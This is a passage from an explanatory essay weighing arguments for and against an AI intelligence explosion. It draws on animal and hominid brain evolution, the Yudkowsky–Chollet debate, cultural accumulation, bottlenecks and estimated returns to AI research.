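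That makes the evidence weak. Suppose someone thinks machines are equally likely to get high or low returns from additional intelligence. If the returns are low, animal lineages were certain to stall. If they are high, the burden of larger brains still made a stall 95% likely. Learning that animals stalled should then lower this person's belief in high returns from 50% to about 49%. To get a stronger result, the sceptic would have to show that brains placed little burden on many animals and still did not grow.

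Observation selection is less of a problem here than in the earlier cases, because we could exist alongside parrots as clever as a human ten-year-old. The absence of such parrots is evidence that evolution does not readily produce that much intelligence, and the disadvantages of larger brains are a good explanation for why.

### Which of these costs machines pay

Some of the costs that stopped animals do not apply to machines, while others do, and machines have some costs that no animal pays.

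| Cost | For animals | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | Hours of feeding and hungry seasons limit the brain | Does not apply, since power plants supply the energy |
| Birth and parental care | Parents must feed the young while their brains grow | Does not apply |
| Growing up | Every individual pays, and many die first | Does not apply, since copies start work fully trained |
| Energy and heat | A fifth or more of a human's resting energy | Large electricity bills and cooling systems |
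| Communication delay | Slow nerves, short distances | Fast signals, sometimes over long distances |
| Learning | Every individual starts again | Expensive training, but only once per model |
| Chips | Does not apply, since bodies build their own neurons | Specialised factories that take years to build |
| Capital | Does not apply | Investors must pay before the returns arrive |

Data centres can draw far more power than any animal. An adult human at rest uses roughly 90 watts, of which the brain takes about 20. One megawatt, a small supply for a data centre, equals the power of 50,000 human brains, or about 20.7 million kilocalories of food a day. Resting energy use usually rises with the three-quarter power of body weight, so an animal would have to weigh about 20,000 tonnes to use that much at rest. The largest blue whales weigh less than a hundredth of that. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour,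 a megawatt of electricity costs $100 an hour.

A megawatt could power about 50,000 human brains, but computer chips may need more energy than a brain to do the same work. If they needed a thousand times as much, a megawatt of chips would do the thinking of only 50 people. That is still far more thinking than any animal's body could support, and developers could add more power without waiting for evolution to improve an animal's diet.

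Communication delay also limits machines, although signals in cables travel more than a million times as fast as signals in nerves. Light takes 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, and a 3 gigahertz processor completes 100 million cycles in that time. A single mind spread over several continents would therefore spend much of its time waiting for messages between its parts, unless it could divide its work into pieces that rarely need to communicate.

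The comparison with animals still supports the claim that more intelligence always takes more resources. An AI company, like a lineage of guppies, will stop adding intelligence when the next increase uses more resources than it brings in. In the earlier example, each doubling of the brain took twice as much energy as the last, so ten doublings multiplied the energy needed to run it by about a thousand. An AI's running cost would grow the same way if the price of computing stayed constant.

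An animal's intelligence could never reduce the energy needed to grow and run neurons, but an AI that designs better chips or more efficient programs lowers the price of its own next improvement. If each round of improvement halves the price of computing, developers can double their computing each round without spending more, and growth can continue. If each round lowers the price by only 10%, each doubling multiplies the total cost by 1.8, to 357 times the original after ten rounds. An intelligence explosion would then soon depend on how much money its backers had. If the savings come from better programs, the next round can start as soon as someone has tested them, but new chips require factories and power stations, which could stretch each round to several years.

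## What the growth of the human brain says about runaway improvement

A sceptic about runaway AI can cite even the one animal lineage in which intelligence took off, our own. Brains in the human lineage took millions of years to reach between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and then they stopped growing. The sceptic can argue that if greater intelligence made further gains come faster, growth should have sped up instead.

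The australopiths, early upright relatives of humans, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size then tripled over about four million years (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*). *Collective action and the collaborative brain* attributes the growth within the genus *Homo* to several bursts, plus slow change within *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The table gives the adult brain sizes that González-Forero and Gardner used for six species (2018, *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*).

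| Species | Brain (kg) | Body (kg) | Brain size relative to a typical mammal of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 0.60 | 32 | 3.9 times |
| *Homo ergaster* | 0.85 | 56 | 3.6 times |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.98 | 55 | 4.2 times |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1.16 | 54 | 5.0 times |
| Neanderthals | 1.44 | 66 | 5.3 times |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1.31 | 51 | 5.9 times |

Four million years is about 160,000 generations, so the brain gained roughly five milligrams per generation, a fraction of the weight of a grain of rice. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks these fossils are evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible.

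### Why brains grew when they could have shrunk

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that in a species near evolutionary balance, an extra unit of energy adds about the same number of surviving offspring whether the body spends it on the brain or on the immune system. If the immune system gave a better return, selection would favour animals that spent more energy on it, until the returns were equal again.

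Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking is of little use, as for a hunter who already outwits every deer, the brain should shrink and the animal should use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominid brains (those of humans and their extinct relatives) grew. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design increased the benefit of added brain tissue, and that extra thinking continued to bring substantial benefits.

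He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics. More efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting, because people respond to cheaper light by using much more of it. A simple model shows when the same thing happens to brains. Let B be the size of the brain and e the thinking it does per unit of tissue, so that total thinking is eB. Suppose the value of one more unit of thinking falls in proportion to (eB)^(−1/ε), where a higher ε means a slower fall. Selection enlarges the brain until another unit of tissue is worth only its energy cost c:

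e × (eB)^(−1/ε) = c, and therefore B = e^(ε−1) / c^ε.

If ε is 2, doubling the brain's efficiency doubles its size and quadruples the amount of thinking. If ε is ½, the same improvement shrinks the brain by 29% and increases thinking by only 41%. So if brains grow as they become more efficient, ε must be above 1. The value of extra thinking falls in both cases, so Yudkowsky's argument counts against sharply diminishing returns but not against diminishing returns in general.

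Under the formula, brains can also grow without any improvement in design. If food becomes easier to get, c falls and the brain grows whatever the value of ε. A change in habitat that made intelligence more useful would also make the brain grow. Growth alone therefore doesn't show that hominid brains became better designed.

Yudkowsky credits design because selection can change the size of an organ quickly, and the guppy experiments support this premise. If enlargement accounted for half of the 15% difference that five generations of breeding produced, and selection continued at that rate, a fourfold increase would take about 100 generations. Hominids took more than a thousand times as long, which suggests that something other than size had to change. But that could have been food as easily as better neural circuits.

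### A redesigned brain or a bigger one

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She counted about 86 billion neurons in it, close to what one would expect for a primate brain of its size. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so by her estimate a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate brains fit far more neurons into the same mass, and humans have the largest primate brain.

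Her neuron counts don't show how the neurons connect, so they cannot rule out important changes in design. Yudkowsky himself says that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. He doesn't expect a completely new organ, because evolution builds complex machinery slowly. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, then A must become common before selection can favour B.

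The implications for AI depend on whether brain size or brain design contributed more to human intelligence. If humans became more intelligent mainly by adding neurons, AI developers might make large gains by giving existing designs more computing power. If the improvement came mainly from better design, an AI could gain more by rewriting its software, which is faster than adding computing power. Fossils can't settle the question because they preserve the brain's size but not its circuits.

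### Where the growth stopped

Yudkowsky accepts that human brain size has stopped increasing. Difficult childbirth explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head could hold a superintelligent brain. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours. He concludes that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains, and that the returns to brain size may have levelled off.

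This could mean that larger brains stopped adding much ability, or that extra ability stopped adding offspring. Yudkowsky illustrates the second possibility with the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence and had only one child. The first possibility would matter much more to an AI developer, and differences among living people give a little information about it. Brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, though childhood nutrition or disease could affect both, and people whose brains are 25% larger than average are not superintelligent.

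Brains may even have shrunk. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and concluded that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the past century, and very few came from the period when the decline supposedly began. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that brain size had not changed for 30,000 years, and probably not for 300,000. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why.

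Neither result shows that people became less intelligent. In the model above, if ε is ½, a brain that becomes 10% more efficient shrinks by about 5% but does 5% more thinking. The sceptic needs only the claim that brains have not continued to grow, which both groups accept.

### The missing loop

Hominids, like other animals, lacked the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion requires. Natural selection changed their brains, and it did not become more effective at improving brains as hominids became more intelligent.

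To see how much the loop matters, suppose a mind starts with an ability of 1 and improves for four units of time. In one case, an outside process such as natural selection gives it a steady push. In the other, the push equals the mind's current ability. The result also depends on whether each further gain takes more work.

| Work needed for each further unit of ability | Final ability with a steady outside push | Final ability when the mind improves itself |
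|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 5 | 55 |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 3 | 5 |
| Rises with the square of ability | 2.4 | 3 |

Hominid evolution belongs in the middle column, where even the most favourable row produces no runaway growth. The slow growth of the brain is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the fossils support an explosion only if they show that each gain took roughly the same amount of work, because the lower rows never produce runaway growth.

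Yudkowsky argues that the work did stay roughly constant. By his dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If improvement had become ten times harder, one would expect the second period to be far longer. He admits that his choice of species is arbitrary and that he judges the overall trend in brain size, tools and throat shape by eye.

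The trend could also look steady because selection for intelligence grew stronger as the work grew harder. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did intensify, since brains are more likely to decide a contest between humans than one between scorpions. He replies that selection cannot make up for very small benefits. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about

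2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations. If the benefits of new mutations had fallen this far, brain evolution would have slowed dramatically.

The formula gives a minimum reproductive benefit, which may differ from the benefit in ability. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can lead to many more children. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem, which weakens his interpretation of the fossils. He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. But Neanderthals did come close, and our ancestors may have helped eliminate them.

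Hominids did have a weaker kind of feedback. In the 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guesses that getting better at understanding others led to self-understanding, then language, then politics, which rewarded people for outwitting each other. He calls this a cascade, in which one change makes a different one possible. In a cycle, the output of a process repeatedly becomes its input, as when an AI designs a better AI designer. A cascade can produce a sudden jump and then end when the next useful change is out of reach.

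### Stall or breakthrough

Yudkowsky therefore predicts that any mind trying to improve itself without help will stall if its improvements are small compared with what long periods of selection achieved. If they are large enough to sustain further improvement, he thinks each one will help with the next, and the mind will break through into rapid growth. He expects few minds to fall between these cases, and expects those few to move steadily towards a breakthrough.

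The table shows how this prediction could fail. If the work needed for each gain rises in proportion to ability, a self-improving mind adds the same amount in every period and neither stalls nor breaks through. A long series of AIs that designed their successors without human help, each adding about as much as the last, would be good evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction. If every such series stopped at about the same level, that would be consistent with his prediction, but it would give the sceptic reason to suspect a general limit.

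In 2013 Yudkowsky counted all existing AIs as stalled. The systems that now do part of Anthropic's research are harder to classify, because people still supervise them and supply their hardware. Their progress does not yet show what a mind can do without outside help.

He makes a more specific prediction about progress just below human level. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach that of *Homo sapiens*, since most of the evolution required had already happened by the time of *Homo erectus*. This assumes that what was relatively easy for evolution will also be relatively easy for engineers. He concedes that the two could differ, but sees no particular reason to expect such a slowdown.

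### What hominids needed larger brains for

McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that children's slow growth leaves human bodies smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. Some benefit must have outweighed this delay. If the benefit was an advantage in competing for mates or status, counting offspring would overstate how useful intelligence is for other work. Hominid evolution is more relevant to AI research if the benefit came from solving practical problems.

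González-Forero and Gardner tested these explanations with a mathematical model. Their simulated females divide energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns and stores skills, which the females use to get more energy in four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with a partner, competing against another individual, and joining a partner against a rival pair. The researchers entered measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs and searched for the mixture of challenges that produced human-sized adults.

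The best match to the human brain came from a mix of 60% solitary challenges against nature, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% competition between groups and about 0% competition between individuals. This mix produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. (Among mole rats, the highly cooperative naked mole rat has the smallest brain for its size.) Frequent competition could start an arms race, but it didn't lead to stable, human-sized brains, because energy became so hard to win from large-brained rivals that reproducing early was a better strategy than growing further.

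This result helps Yudkowsky's case, since it suggests that hominids gained from intelligence mainly by dealing with the world around them. But the percentages are the settings that best fit adult brain and body sizes, not measurements of how hominids lived, and the researchers could choose a different mixture for each species. The researchers call the analysis "an illustrative starting point".

The model produces human-sized brains only if young individuals keep getting much better at obtaining energy as they learn more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because a skilled person could still learn from what others knew. This is a conjecture, since their model doesn't explicitly include culture.

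A later version of the model raises a different problem for Yudkowsky's inference. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulated the path from australopith-sized brains to ours and found no direct selection for larger brains. Selection favoured having more mature egg follicles, which determine fertility in the model, and genes that increased the number of these follicles later in life also enlarged the brain. Human brain size could therefore be a by-product of selection for fertility. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that selection for brain size itself must have driven the growth.

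The by-product result follows partly from the model's assumptions that follicles are the only trait directly affecting fertility and that survival is constant. Individuals still use skills to obtain the energy that supports reproduction, so thinking contributes indirectly. But if brain size depends on the whole course of growth and reproduction, it is a poor measure of the return on thinking, and fossils alone don't provide enough evidence for Yudkowsky's calculation.

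### Chimpanzees were not competing to do science

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives another reason why the human jump might not recur in AI. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI will probably transform the world through continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Christiano's argument about chimpanzees at length in his essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

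Chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or passing on knowledge. A few simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but would have done little for the individual chimpanzee that had them. Once such abilities helped individuals survive and reproduce, they could improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the simple improvements along the way, and usefulness should rise more smoothly. On this view, AI would still become powerful and growth might become very rapid, but somewhat weaker systems would have large effects first.

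Ngo doubts that selection explains the whole jump. Culture may be nearly useless until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the expected length of the transmission chain is 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 90% to 95% increases that length from 10 to 20, and raising p to 99% increases it to 100. A small improvement in the brain could therefore bring a large gain in culture, even under steady selection for culture. One commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

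Ngo also thinks developers could overlook simple improvements, as researchers did when they neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them. He gave only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple, powerful change. Christiano's argument requires developers to be much better than evolution at pursuing useful abilities, which seems likely, but it also requires them to avoid long oversights. If they miss an important idea while computing power keeps growing, finding it later could cause a larger jump than finding it earlier would have.

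### Accumulated culture as the source of human power

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that humans owe their dominance mainly to learning from one another. He describes tests in which young children did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Well-equipped European explorers starved where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked the locals' inherited knowledge.

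Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes that comparing future AI to humans among chimpanzees is misleading. Humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, and nobody can take that step again. Better theories and machines would extend what people already have. If larger individual brains explain only a small part of humans' advance over chimpanzees, one improved machine is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many software designers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

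Vinding also uses chess to argue that humans may be closer to the limits of ability than people assume. A beginner's rating is around 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the champion is much larger than the gap between the champion and perfect play. But chess has fixed rules and a best possible result, while scientific research has no comparable known ceiling. Vinding accepts that chess doesn't represent every ability.

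Yudkowsky grants that the more credit one gives to language and writing, the less remains for individual brains. But he doubts that humans have already collected most of the gains from sharing knowledge. AIs might be able to copy skills to one another perfectly, which people cannot do. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which is hard to explain if humans gained the ability to accumulate knowledge in a single step. Still, he admits that the first small amount of sharing could be the most valuable. A thousand people who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million who pass on 1%.

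Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributes the jump to an unusual feature of evolution. Each brain learns for a lifetime and then dies, while genes change only slightly between generations. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. Once humans could build on what earlier generations had learned, progress was bound to accelerate. He sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI, because developers don't discard nearly everything a system has learned before each small change to its design.

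The cultural explanation is therefore evidence against a lone AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else. It is much weaker evidence against rapid growth by millions of AIs that share their discoveries, because those AIs could accumulate knowledge faster than people ever have. The closest human comparison for such a population is a whole society, which can keep using its knowledge to build better tools even though its members cannot redesign their brains.

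## Why no person or civilisation has exploded in intelligence

AI researcher François Chollet applied the argument from absence to people and societies in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Billions of human brains have existed, he writes, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He thinks civilisation may eventually build one, but only through the work of countless people over a very long time, using books, mathematics and computers. Chollet expects the resulting AI to be one more contributor to civilisation, no more able than any of us to design something greater than itself.

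The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021). He points out that some people have an IQ of 160, but none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a mind cleverer than one's own. Chiang thinks that civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, improves itself. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to his article, mostly accepts this. The physicist David Deutsch has remarked that the world already has billions of general intelligences, and a sceptic can ask why a few artificial ones should make a difference.

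### Billions of brains but few attempts

If each of the roughly 117 billion people born so far counts as an independent chance to build a greater intelligence, their failure implies that each person's probability of success is at most about one in 40 billion. But nearly all of them died before anyone had built a computer. If we count only people who have worked on AI, and there have been a million of them, the limit rises to about three in a million. Even this assumes that every researcher tried to build a greater intelligence alone, and hardly any of them did.

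An AI could also work alongside many others. GovAI estimates how many researchers a single company could replace once AI reaches expert level, assuming it costs about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day, so this is enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but the leading companies employ only thousands. Chollet compares one AI with one person, but the relevant comparison is between millions of AIs and the few thousand people who built them.

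Chiang's example has a different weakness. Nobody can open a living brain and rewrite its connections, so our failure to raise anyone's IQ by 30 points may reflect a lack of access to the brain rather than a lack of intelligence. AI developers can change any part of their systems and have repeatedly made them more capable.

Chiang also discusses compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions for a computer. Some compilers also make the resulting program run faster. Such a compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but its output stays the same, so compiling itself again brings no further speedup. The improvement stops because the compiler applies a fixed set of techniques. A programmer who thinks of a new technique can improve it further, and in an intelligence explosion the AI would be doing the programmer's job.

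Deutsch argues, at a deeper level, that AI will not surpass us because people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand, so no mind can be superhuman in any important sense. Even if he is right about what people can understand, he has not shown how long they would need. A cheap phone and a supercomputer can run the same programs in principle, but the supercomputer may finish in an hour what takes the phone a century. Most of the gain in Chalmers's accelerating example comes from speed.

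In a passage that Vinding quotes, Naam argues that groups of people working with machines are greater-than-human intelligences that are already all around us and drive science forward in ways that no unaided person could. Such groups have existed for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion, which makes them a better comparison than lone geniuses. They are still a poor model of a single large mind, because people exchange ideas slowly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together, with advice from four strong players.

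### People vary little compared with possible minds

Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's game as one of many examples in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he goes through Chollet's essay almost line by line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the reply.

Chollet argues that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with the highest IQs would achieve far more than everyone else and take over the world. They don't, so he concludes that their surroundings limit them and would limit a superhuman AI too. Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning implies that humans couldn't achieve far more than chimpanzees, yet people have walked on the Moon.

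The comparison works because all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average, or ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had a complex mental ability that other people lack, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If an ability needs ten separate genes and half the population has each one, only one person in 1,024 inherits all ten. That is too rare for selection to favour the genes because of that ability, so complex abilities evolve only when nearly everyone has most of the required genes.

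Yudkowsky also argues that the limits of a genius are only weak evidence against powerful AI. Even if a mind with a hundred times von Neumann's brain, thinking a million times faster, could transform industry within a year, von Neumann himself would probably have achieved no more than he did. His career is therefore about equally probable whether or not such a mind would be powerful, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

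Chollet could answer that even a very large brain needs a body, a culture and years of experience. He cites children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience but sees no evidence that the amount must be large. An AI might need three days of practice where a person needs thirty years.

His main evidence in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that had just learned the board game Go without studying any human games. By playing against itself, it far surpassed the best human players within three days, although people had been improving their play for centuries. The result disproves the rule that no single system can go much further than civilisation has gone. AlphaGo Zero was weaker evidence about research, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could play millions of games entirely on a computer.

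Developers have since extended this kind of learning. GovAI reports recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. An automated pipeline has also produced research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Learning by trial and error may be much slower in biology, where each laboratory test may take weeks.

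### Has civilisation's progress been linear?

Chollet also argues against an explosion from the history of civilisation, which he says has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years with roughly linear progress. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves no faster now than in 1920, even though far more people do research. In the podcast *François Chollet* (AI Podcast Clips), he says he would measure progress by the significance of the discoveries made in each period, not by the number of published papers, because that number shows how many resources science consumes.

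He attributes the linear trend to bottlenecks. When one part of a system improves, another starts to hold the system back. For example, as knowledge grows, scientists spend longer in training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate.

Yudkowsky objects that world output has grown exponentially, and *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, another reply to Chollet, makes the same claim about civilisation's progress. But Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hinder a single unified AI, and allows that physics may be running out of discoveries. This concession is significant because science is the part of civilisation that most resembles AI research, and Yudkowsky only suggests an explanation for its slowness.

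The dispute also depends on how progress is measured. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the transistor count grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly, at five per decade. Experts who compare the significance of discoveries across decades may be counting something like doublings. For an intelligence explosion, the useful measure is how much each advance adds to the ability to do more research, and neither world output nor the significance of discoveries captures that directly.

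Exponential growth is not an explosion, because its doubling time stays the same. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Yudkowsky's evidence refutes the claim that self-improving systems can only grow linearly, but a sceptic can still say that civilisation's growth has not sped up in recent decades.

### How much a bottleneck slows things down

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of a bottleneck. Let f be the fraction of research time that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, and let s be the speed-up of everything else. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

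1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If 10% of a project's time cannot be shortened, doing the rest a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 9.9. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with no extra computers, might make progress 50 times faster. That implies that about 2% of the original research time is a fixed delay. Nobody has measured the fixed share for AI research, and it will differ between projects.

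Chollet is therefore right that a bottleneck can cancel out most of an improvement, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. Researchers can also work on the bottleneck, as farmers and engineers have repeatedly done when a growing economy ran short of something. Chollet's argument that bottlenecks keep progress linear requires new ones to appear as fast as people or machines remove the old ones.

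### The explosion that may already have happened

Human history does contain acceleration over longer periods. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives these rough figures for the world's population.

| Year | Population | Years until it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
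| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |

More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, so food production more than doubled when the population doubled, and the next doubling came sooner. This feedback weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. An economy run by AI could restore the feedback, since a company can spend its income on more machines that do research.

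Hanson divides the history of the world economy into three growth modes. He roughly estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. The first transition made growth about 250 times faster and the second about 65 times faster. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. But two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and estimates of prehistoric hunters' output involve a lot of guesswork.

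In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew explosively, nobody could predict where it would lead, and human life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies even emerged as vast inhuman systems that process information and control people's lives.

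If Shalizi is right, the claim that no intelligence explosion has occurred can't be used to argue that one is impossible. This is a particular problem for Chollet, because he counts civilisation as a self-improving intelligence. On that definition, the period from 1760 to 1918 looks like an acceleration that the bottlenecks he describes failed to prevent. He could reply that the acceleration took several generations and then slowed down.

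A sceptic can instead argue that explosions are possible but slow enough for societies to adapt, as the Industrial Revolution was. This is more defensible, but industrialisation could go only as fast as people could grow up, learn trades and build factories. Software that improves software does not have these limits, so the pace of the nineteenth century is weak evidence of how fast AI could improve.

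### What decides whether progress accelerates

Better AI supplies more research, but each advance may need more research than the last. Whether improvement speeds up depends on the balance between these two effects. Economists summarise it with r, the number of times the ability of software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

If software ability A is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r, then doubling A requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the last one took, is

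2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This is 0.71 if r is 2, 1 if r is 1, and 2 if r is 0.5. Assuming the first doubling takes one month, the table shows the results over ten doublings, which multiply ability by about a thousand.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 43 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 15 months | 4.5 years |
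| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

The formula leaves out limits on hardware and the time needed to train new systems. The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because physics limits what a given computer can do. Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress when they wrote, including the gains from new hardware.

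Returns can also fall much more steeply than a constant r allows. A blog post from Princeton's centre for information technology policy models intelligence as growing at a rate proportional to its logarithm, much as chess programs get diminishing gains from extra computing power. After a time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T × log(T). Intelligence after 10,000 periods would be only about 13 times as high as after 1,000, so in this model a machine could improve itself indefinitely without causing an intelligence explosion.

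### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. GovAI cites the same paper for similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and drug development.

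Sceptics about runaway AI often cite this result, which shows that ideas about chips became much harder to find but not that r is below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, or five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson report a similar value, about 5, for the price of computing on graphics chips, but they warn that it may be too high because it counts gains from mass production and experience as gains from research.

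Chips nevertheless did not produce an explosion, because people did most of the research. A better chip helped engineers design the next one but did not replace them, so doubling chip performance did not come close to doubling the amount of research. Even if a field's r is above 1, its progress accelerates without outside help only when its products can do its research. No past science or technology has met that condition, which is a simpler explanation for the absence of explosions than a universal law of bottlenecks.

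### Is r above 1 for AI?

For software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch, which compared improvements in efficiency with growth in research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning and optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
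| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upwards because they miss new capabilities and improvements made after training, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which an explosion driven by software alone would lack. Both work on AI forecasting, Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. They raise this to about 90% if AI also designs chips and robots build them, though that would start more slowly because it requires factories.

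Newer estimates have not settled the question. GovAI cites central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. If r stayed near the central values and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The estimates measure research effort by the number of people who publish papers. If researchers outside the field contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimates could be too high or too low.

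The need for computing power is the most serious problem for the optimistic values. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether AI companies can replace computing power with more research labour. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so automated researchers could continue to make progress with a fixed stock of computers. But if progress requires experiments as large as the biggest training runs, adding researchers does little once the computers are busy. Researchers can sometimes predict how large systems will behave from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, but nobody knows how many important discoveries researchers can make this way.

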